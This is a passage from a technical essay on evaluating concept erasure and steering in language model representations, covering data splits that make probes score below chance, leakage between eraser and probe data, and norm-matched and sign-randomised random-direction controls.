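Gender in the biographies doesn't fit the calculation either. With the usual training set of more than 250,000 biographies, an ideal linear reader should reach about 54% accuracy if the vectors are normally distributed, but the measured accuracy is 58.6%. One possible reason is that equal averages limit a probe's loss but not its accuracy, so a probe may do better on data that isn't normally distributed. 4d/n estimates only one source of error, so it can't replace a test on separate data.

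### Probes that score below chance

A different mistake can push a probe well below chance. Suppose a researcher fits LEACE on a whole dataset, then cross-validates a probe inside it, training on four fifths of the edited CVs and testing on the remaining fifth. The mean difference over the whole dataset is zero. If every fifth has the same mix of groups, then

0.8 × (training difference) + 0.2 × (test difference) = 0

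so the test difference is −4 times the training difference. Whichever way race happens to point in the training folds, it points the opposite way in the test fold. The probe learns the accidental training difference and ranks the test CVs backwards.

The effect can be very large. The squared training difference is about d/n, so the gap in the test fold is −4√(d/n) standard deviations. With d = 768, a probe that uses the training difference as its direction has an expected AUROC of 0.11 at n = 4,000 and 0.35 at n = 40,000. A logistic regression that also has to estimate the covariances would have a less extreme AUROC, but still below 0.5.

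Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, ran into this problem with brain scans. They tried to predict gender from the scans of 217 people without relying on brain size, which on its own predicted gender with an F1 score of about 0.8. They used regression to subtract the part of each measurement that brain size predicts. When they did this on the whole dataset before cross-validation, the classifier did worse than expected, and in some scenarios significantly worse than chance. The bias grew with the number of measurements and with the strength of the correlation between brain size and gender. In simulations with random data, accuracy fell below chance when the correlations between measurements and target were closer to zero than chance alone would make them.

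Refitting the regression on only the training data in each fold removed the bias. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* follows this procedure and tests its classifiers on a separate group of people.

However, refitting inside each fold isn't enough to check an eraser. Snoek and colleagues removed one variable and predicted another, but here the probe has to predict the attribute that the eraser removed. If both are fitted on the training folds, the averages there are equal, so the probe learns a constant score and gets 0.5 on any test data. The eraser and the probe need separate training data, as the expected results for d = 768 show.

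| Data for the eraser | Data for the probe | Data for the test | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 CVs | The same CVs | The same CVs | 0.50 |
| 4,000 CVs | The same CVs | New CVs | 0.50 |
| 4,000 CVs | Four fifths of the same CVs | The other fifth | 0.11 |
| 4,000 CVs | 4,000 other CVs | New CVs | 0.67 |

All four rows describe the same eraser, which leaves an ideal linear reader an AUROC of 0.73 on new CVs.

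A probe that scores far below chance still reveals the attribute, because anyone can reverse its predictions. Suppose a hospital fits LEACE on the 4,000 embeddings it releases, half of them from patients with a chest tube, and a recipient already knows the tube status of four fifths of the patients. The recipient can take the difference between the mean embeddings of known patients with and without a tube, reverse it, and use it to rank the remaining patients with an AUROC of about 0.89. A recipient who knows the status of half the patients reaches about 0.73. He et al. tested erasers fitted on the released embeddings, but they kept the attacker's training data out of the fit, so their results don't cover this attack.

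*The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) shows that below-chance scores can also arise when researchers balance an experiment over the full dataset but ignore that balance when splitting it for cross-validation. The paper also cites datasets on which many kinds of classifier score below chance regardless of how they are validated. A researcher who gets 0.4 after erasure should therefore check the splits first rather than report the result as unusually thorough erasure.

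### What else the two can share

Separate rows are not enough if the rows have something else in common. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) examines such problems across 2,047 datasets and acknowledges that even its clean baseline has one. Random cross-validation scatters related observations across the folds, which makes results look better than they would be on unrelated data. For the CV model, the eraser and the probe may share any of the following:

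- People. CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person, so a random split would put most people on both sides.
- Names. If a study uses 40 names, its mean difference includes whatever is peculiar to those 40. Suppose the name accounts for just 1% of the variance in each coordinate. On new names, an eraser fitted on 40 names then leaves a squared remainder of at least 0.77, as much as one fitted on 4,000 independent CVs, no matter how many CVs carry each name.
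- Templates. An eraser fitted on one layout or prompt may depend on it, as Nguyen and Tan found with bulleted lists.
- The channel. If all the CVs signal race through names, the split tests new names at best.
- The choice of layer. With 800 test CVs, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02. A researcher who edits each of 24 layers in turn and reports the lowest score would come out about 0.04 too low on average if the layers' errors were independent.
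- The family of probe. An eraser designed to defeat logistic regression will look best when logistic regression checks it. Simai and colleagues searched for the strongest probe before choosing a five-layer network for their main results.

### A design that keeps them apart

He and colleagues divide the patients, or the people in the photographs, into five folds and use each fold once as the test set. They then split the people in the other four folds into part A (80%) and part B (20%), and set aside a tenth of each for validation.

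| Model | Training data | Data for choosing settings | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | Part A | None | None |
| Same-data probe for the attribute | Part A | None | Part A |
| Probes for the authorised task | Part A | Validation data from A | Test fold |
| Attackers | Part B | Validation data from B | Test fold |

The eraser is fitted without the attackers' data, and the test fold is not used to train or select any model. For the photographs, He and colleagues also explored data from only 20% of the people and set aside the rest until they had fixed their hypotheses. They set aside no X-ray data in this way and had already run exploratory analyses on it.

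Part B has to be large enough to choose an attacker as well as train one. In the X-ray data, its validation set had only one to nine images per fold with a tube and no collapsed lung. That was too few to pick the attacker that best found tubes within a diagnosis, so the researchers picked by overall performance. With DINOv2 embeddings, the chosen attackers reached a conditional AUROC of 0.671, while the neural network alone reached 0.723.

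This design can be extended to test for cross-channel leakage. Suppose the CVs signal race through names, colleges or dialect:

1. Split the people behind the CVs into part A, part B and a test set, and keep every version of one person's CV in the same part. Use different names, colleges and templates in each part. This requires enough of them. With two colleges per racial group, as in Karvonen and Marks's test, three separate sets are impossible.
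2. Fix the layer, the eraser's settings and the kinds of probe before looking at the test set, or choose them on validation data.
3. Leave out one channel, say dialect. Fit the eraser on the CVs in part A that signal race through names or colleges.
4. Train new probes, both linear and nonlinear, on the dialect CVs in part B.
5. Test them on the dialect CVs in the test set. Compute the AUROC overall and within groups that matter, such as qualified candidates.
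6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with no eraser, and again with an eraser fitted on the same number of dialect CVs from part A.
7. Leave out names, then colleges, in the same way.

The comparison in step 6 helps distinguish cross-channel leakage from sampling error. If dialect stays readable at 0.76 after the eraser fitted on names and colleges, and at 0.58 after the one fitted on dialect, sampling error can account for the 0.58 but not for the gap between the two scores. Without the second eraser, the researcher could mistake error from a small sample for cross-channel leakage.

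The probe in step 4 has to train on the channel that the eraser missed. Training a probe on names and testing it on dialect measures whether the two channels encode race in the same direction, and the probe may fail even if dialect clearly reveals race.

Researchers should avoid balancing the test set by discarding cases. Snoek and colleagues dropped people from the brain-scan data until brain size and gender were nearly uncorrelated. The classifier often did better than before, even though the sample had shrunk by 40% to 46%, because the procedure tended to drop people who were hard to classify. Weighting the cases, or pairing CVs from the start, avoids this selection bias.

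To decide what counts as above chance, He and colleagues shuffled the attribute labels in the attackers' training data and repeated the attack. They set the noise level at the score that only 2.5% of these runs exceeded, with a minimum of 0.52. The noise level was 0.578 for the X-rays and 0.523 for the photographs. To compute confidence intervals, they resampled people rather than individual images.

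The next table lists what a probe's failure supports under increasingly strict splits, assuming the probe has enough data to detect a leak.

| What the eraser has not seen | What the probe's failure supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the probe uses the fitting data | The code meets the equal-averages condition | Any new data |
| The probe's and test set's rows | This kind of probe fails on new CVs from the same people | New people and names |
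| Their people, names and templates | It fails on new people who signal race in the same way | Other channels |
| Their channel as well | It fails on a channel that the eraser did not see | Channels that nobody included |

None of these splits covers a kind of probe that the researcher didn't train, or the layers after the edit.

### The same-data check as a test of the code

The check on the fitting data is still worth running because the right answer is known in advance. EleutherAI uses it as the example in the instructions for its LEACE software. The example creates 2,048 artificial 128-dimensional vectors and shows that logistic regression learns something from them before LEACE is applied and nothing from the same vectors afterward.

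An AUROC other than 0.5 in this check points to a fault. The program may have edited one layer and measured another, paired the vectors with the wrong labels when fitting, transposed a matrix or failed to apply the edit. The optimiser may also have stopped too early, so the example in EleutherAI's instructions runs it with a tolerance of zero, and He and colleagues did their eraser computations in double precision. The check misses faults that affect the eraser and the probe alike. If a mistake shuffles the race labels before either uses them, LEACE removes a chance difference between the shuffled groups and leaves the real difference almost unchanged, but the probe still scores 0.5.

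## What a random-direction baseline can and cannot show

Suppose an employer erases race from the CV model's vectors, and the gap in interview rates shrinks. Removing race may be the cause, but any edit of that size might have disturbed the model enough to change its decisions. A researcher can test this by making comparable edits along random directions and checking whether the gap shrinks as much.

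Elazar and colleagues used a random-direction control in their amnesic probing experiments, deleting as many random directions as INLP had deleted. If the random deletion did less damage, they concluded that INLP had removed directions that mattered for predicting words. Otherwise, they concluded that they had no evidence that the model used the property. The strength of this reasoning depends on what makes two edits comparable.

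### Why one random direction is too weak

In a space with 768 dimensions, deleting one random direction removes on average 1/768, or 0.13%, of a vector's squared length, measured from the average representation. An attribute's direction can account for much more. If it accounts for 4%, deleting it moves a typical vector by 20% of its length, about 5.5 times as far as the 3.6% from deleting a random direction. Deleting the attribute's direction may therefore do more damage simply because it changes the vector more.

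*Geometric Evolution Maps* compares deleting a concept's direction with deleting a random one, across 472 combinations of concept and language model. Deleting the concept's direction reduced the separation between the two groups' averages by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. In every combination, the concept's direction produced a larger reduction than any of the ten random directions. This was almost inevitable, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space hardly overlaps with the difference between the averages. The reduction from a random direction also shrinks as models get wider, so the paper does not treat the ratio of the two reductions as a measure of effect size.

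Deleting a random direction of equal norm may not change the representation by an equal amount. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deleted a direction linked to derailed responses at all 80 layers of a language model. In two test runs of 50 responses each, the number that derailed fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Deleting a random direction "of equal norm" left 19 and 23 derailed responses. Both directions were unit vectors, but how far the representation moves when a unit vector is projected out depends on how much of the representation lies along it. The random deletion changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the responses, so it had some effect on the model. But a tiny change can alter one word and then everything that follows, so this doesn't show that the two edits were equally large.

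### Matching the size of the edit

A norm-matched control moves each input's vector as far as the real edit does, but along a random unit vector v. For an eraser that deletes the direction u, the two edits are

real: h′ = h − (h·u)u

control: h′ = h − (h·u)v

The researcher draws one random v, applies it to every input, measures the model's decisions, and repeats this with many other draws. For any other eraser r, the random change should match the length of r(h) − h.

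The control does not match the real edit perfectly. With the 4% direction, the real edit reduces the vectors' average squared length to 96% of its original value, while the control raises it to about 104%. Later layers may work less well on vectors that are unusually long or that vary along an unfamiliar direction. The control would then do too much damage, making the real edit seem less harmful than it is.

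Another option is to delete random directions until they remove as much variance as the real edit did. If each direction removes 0.13%, it takes about 31 to reach 4%. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) did something similar with the features of a sparse autoencoder. It selected random features to switch off, adding more until their combined contribution to the vector matched that of the features under study in length.

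Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, compared LEACE with random erasures of matched energy (squared length) in BERT, measuring how much each edit shrank the distance between sentences that differed in one concept. At layer 11, erasing negation with LEACE shrank it by 9.9%, erasing sentiment by 6.8% and erasing entailment by 3.1%. The random erasures shrank it by 0.1% in each case. At layer 3, erasing entailment with LEACE also had almost no effect. Comparing against matched erasures gives better evidence than comparing against unmatched ones, because the size of the edit can't explain the difference.

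### What other controls hold fixed

Two edits can be alike in length and still differ in other ways that matter to the model.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of random directions | Dimensions deleted | Distance moved |
| Norm-matched random direction | Distance moved | Whether vectors normally vary along that direction |
| Random deletions of equal variance | Total variance removed | Number of directions |
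| Random directions within the main activation subspace | Rough region of the space | Distance moved, unless also matched |
| Eraser fitted to shuffled labels | Data and fitting method | Distance moved |
| Direction from sign-randomised pairs | Pairs and fitting method | Overlap with the real direction, which can be large |
| Equal disruption of unrelated outputs | Effect on other prompts | Distance moved |

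A random baseline that matches only the number of directions deleted can fail at both extremes. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated part of the amnesic probing study on BERT, which predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any edit. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each deletion.

| Property and method | Directions deleted | Real deletion | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
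| Fine part of speech, INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Coarse part of speech, INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Grammatical relation, LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech, LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech, LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions cover the whole space, and deleting them leaves nothing. No edit could have done more damage than that control. INLP's directions probably overlapped more, which would explain why INLP did less damage. With 12 directions, the random deletion removes 1.6% of the variance on average and does almost no damage to BERT, so nearly any edit that moves the vectors noticeably would do more.

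Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer, as in the original study. Accuracy recovered to between 96.6% and 96.8% after LEACE, compared with 87.1% after INLP deleted grammatical relations. This supports their conclusion that LEACE removes less unrelated information than INLP, and the random deletions alone could not establish that conclusion.

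Fitting an eraser to shuffled labels keeps the whole procedure except the attribute. The mean difference between the shuffled classes is sampling noise, which is largest in the directions where the vectors vary most. Suppose ten of the 768 directions each account for 5% of the variance and the others share the rest equally. Deleting the mean-difference direction from shuffled labels then removes about 2.4% of the variance, 18 times as much as deleting a uniformly random direction.

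LEACE fitted to shuffled labels is a much weaker control. Its average squared change is |δ|²/(δ·Σ⁺δ), which for a noise direction is about 1/768 of the total variance, no more than for a random deletion. The astronomy study's control was a LEACE eraser fitted to shuffled values, so the control edit may have been considerably smaller than the real one. Researchers who use shuffled labels with LEACE should also match the length of the edit.

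### How much the controls overlap with the real direction

The most detailed comparison of controls comes from work on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to its vectors, without deleting anything. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a direction meant to stop the language model Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. The direction was the average difference between the vectors of paired examples.

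They matched edits by disruption instead of length. For a small step of length c along v, the change in the model's output probabilities (the KL divergence) is roughly

½c²(v·Fv)

where F is a matrix that records how sensitive the outputs are to each direction. If v·Fv is nine times as large for one direction as for another, the same disruption takes a step only a third as long. Luo and colleagues chose the step for every direction so that the disruption on unrelated prompts was about the same.

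Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) also show, in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, how poorly length can predict an effect. They isolated the part of a steering direction to which the model's choice between answer letters was most sensitive. That part held 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect they were studying.

Luo and colleagues compared the real direction with three families of 320 random ones:

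- Isotropic directions are equally likely to point anywhere in the space.
- PCA directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's vectors vary most.
- Sign-randomised directions come from the original pairs, but a coin toss decides which member of each pair to subtract from the other.

The real direction raised the score for the intended behaviour by 4.23.

| Family | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the real direction |
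|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| PCA | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

All four draws that beat the real direction had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were close copies. If dᵢ is the difference within pair i and u is the real direction, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = (root mean square of dᵢ·u) / (root mean square of the length of dᵢ)

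If every dᵢ lay along one line, A would be 1, and every coin-toss mixture would lie along that line too. Using more pairs does not help, because the number of pairs cancels out of the formula. The control is therefore least useful when an attribute has a single direction, which is when erasing one direction should work best.

Sign-randomised directions can overlap with the real direction, and this matters more for erasure than for steering because deleting v and deleting −v are the same edit. In Luo and colleagues' sample, the cosines were spread almost symmetrically around zero, and about half were above 0.5 or below −0.5. Deleting any of those directions would remove at least a quarter of the squared length of a mean difference along the real direction. If an eraser fitted on pairs of CVs with swapped names does no better than sign-randomised controls, the controls may have erased race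 too.

Luo and colleagues point out that the test is still valid despite this overlap. Its p-value is correct if, when there is no real effect, each member of a pair is equally likely to come first. But the comparison can't distinguish the real direction from its near copies, so they recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines with the result.

The isotropic directions have the opposite weakness, as they hardly overlap with the real direction. Even so, their average effect was 26.5% of the real direction's. Directions whose cosine with the real direction was about 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those near 0.5 had 85%. Beating isotropic directions therefore doesn't show that the chosen direction is the only one that works, or even that it is close to the best. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

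### How many random directions to draw

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering in four chat models on seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. Raj compared each of 109 steering settings with 20 random directions from each of three families. On average, the real directions moved the probability of the target answer by 0.124 in the intended direction, compared with 0.001 for norm-matched random directions.

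| Control | Average gain | Settings where the real direction exceeded the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | 0.001 | 96% |
| Label-shuffled pairs | 0.001 | 72.5% |
| Equal disruption of unrelated outputs | 0.003 | 84% |

The last column shows that some controls are stronger than others, although their averages look equally weak. A shuffled direction is as likely to point with the real one as against it, so large positive and negative effects can average to almost zero. Researchers should report the spread of the random results as well as their mean.

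The number of draws limits how strong the evidence can be. With B random directions, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random directions that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With B random draws, the real direction counts as one of B + 1 candidates. With 20 draws, the p-value therefore cannot be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, even if the real edit beats all of them by a wide margin. With a single draw, the minimum is 0.5. For this reason, Raj treats the comparison with the 97.5th percentile as descriptive. With the usual interpolation, that percentile of 20 values lies between the two largest. A setting can therefore pass even if one random direction beat the real one, which corresponds to a p-value of 2/21, or 0.095.

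Testing several layers or control families requires more draws. Luo and colleagues wanted significance at the 0.01 level after correcting for three families. With 100 draws, the lowest possible corrected p-value would have been 3/101, or 0.030, so they used 320, which lowers that minimum to 0.0093. A researcher who tests an eraser at each of 24 layers and wants significance at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction needs at least 479 draws per layer.

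Testing on more CVs can't make up for trying too few random directions. It reduces the uncertainty about each edit's effect, but not the variation between random edits, which can be large. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a model's representation and measured how well the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. With as few as three directions, accuracy sometimes matched that of the full representation and sometimes fell far below it. The paper warns that a single random baseline, as in the original amnesic probing study, can lead a researcher to dismiss a feature as irrelevant because of one lucky draw.

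### Three null erasers for brain recordings

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) used random controls with actual erasure. It examined three models trained on EEG, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp, on five clinical tasks. The researchers deleted each of 63 standard features, such as the power in a frequency band, and measured how much the models' task performance fell. Their eraser projects out the directions that covary with the feature, much as SAL does. They also built three null erasers:

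- one deletes a random subspace;
- one goes through the usual fitting procedure after shuffling the feature's values between recordings;
- one is fitted to random numbers in place of the feature.

A model counted as using a feature if erasing the feature caused a performance drop that was statistically distinguishable from zero and larger than the drop from erasing a random subspace. Of the 945 combinations of model, task and feature, 648 met this criterion. Results from the other two null erasers were recorded but not used in the criterion.

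The random subspace had as many dimensions as the feature had columns, between one and six out of 200. The real eraser can't delete more than that, so the control removed at least as many directions. But six random directions remove only 3% of the variance on average, and the directions that covary with a feature may account for far more. The shuffled eraser would have been a better test, since a projection fitted to noise tends to remove high-variance directions. The study's p-values come from resampling the test recordings, so they test whether the drop would recur with other recordings, not whether random edits could cause it.

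The study also trained a new linear probe on the erased vectors to check whether the feature was still readable. A feature could pass this check with up to 35% of its original R² remaining, and failing it did not affect how the study classified the result. This is reasonable for the 648 positive results, since incomplete erasure would normally make the performance drop smaller. It is a problem for the 199 combinations that the study classes as encoded but not used, because the model may still be using a feature that a probe can read after the edit.

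### Beating random directions does not show that the attribute is gone

A random baseline tests whether an edit is specific, meaning its effect depends on the direction and not just on the size of the change. An edit is complete if the attribute is no longer readable afterwards. An edit can be specific without being complete, as in the example where names shift the representation by (2, 0) and dialect by (1, 1). Suppose these two coordinates are the first two of 768. The table gives the AUROC of a new linear probe for race, trained separately on each kind of CV.

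| Edit | Name CVs | Dialect CVs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Delete a random direction | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Norm-matched random direction | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Eraser fitted on names | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The eraser beats practically every random direction on both name CVs and dialect CVs. On dialect CVs, the AUROC after erasure is 0.76, below 0.84, so running the baseline there would give the lowest possible p-value even though race would still be readable.

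The norm-matched control is not a useful test when the probe is refitted, because the control edit can be undone unless the random direction v equals u. The edit gives h′ = h − (h·u)v, so h′·u = (h·u)(1 − u·v). Dividing by 1 − u·v recovers h·u, and adding (h·u)v to h′ then recovers the original vector. A refitted linear probe can therefore read exactly as much as before. If an eraser leaves the attribute less readable than this control does, that shows only that the eraser removed something.

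Norm-matching is useful for testing an edit's effect on the model's decisions, because the later layers are fixed and can't undo the edit in this way. Even in these tests, a random direction is easy to beat. Suppose the model scores candidates by g·h, where h is the representation. Erasing the concept direction u changes the score in proportion to g·u, and the control changes it in proportion to g·v, where v is a random direction. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between g and v is typically about 0.036. If u has a cosine of only 0.1 with g, erasing it will therefore affect the score more than erasing 99% of random directions would, even though most of what the model uses lies in other directions.

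An effect specific to one direction may still not come from the intended attribute. Gao and colleagues built steering directions from questions where A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters. In two of the new arrangements, where every meaning had a new letter, the directions still favoured the old letters, by 3.00 and 3.07 on their scale. The effect on the intended meanings was slightly negative, at −0.33 and −0.97. They had already subtracted the effect of random directions, so that control could not have revealed that the effect followed the letters. On another dataset, the effect followed the meaning.

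Luo and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested whether steering made models correct users who were wrong. It did in all four combinations of model and measure, but in three of them it also made the models less likely to support users who were right, which looks more like a general tendency to disagree. An eraser fitted on names could likewise have its effect because it removes information about social class or gender. A random direction is unrelated to class and gender as well, so comparing the eraser with one can't rule out this explanation.

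An edit's side effects also need their own test. In Raj's study, steering settings chosen to preserve performance on three benchmarks still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems, by 10.24 percentage points on average. Avitan and colleagues report leakage of the erased attribute separately from damage to other attributes.

To test whether the erasure is complete, a researcher still needs refitted probes on people and channels that the eraser has not seen. The 0.84 that remains after a random deletion is the wrong standard for those probes, because an eraser can get below it and still leave most of the signal.
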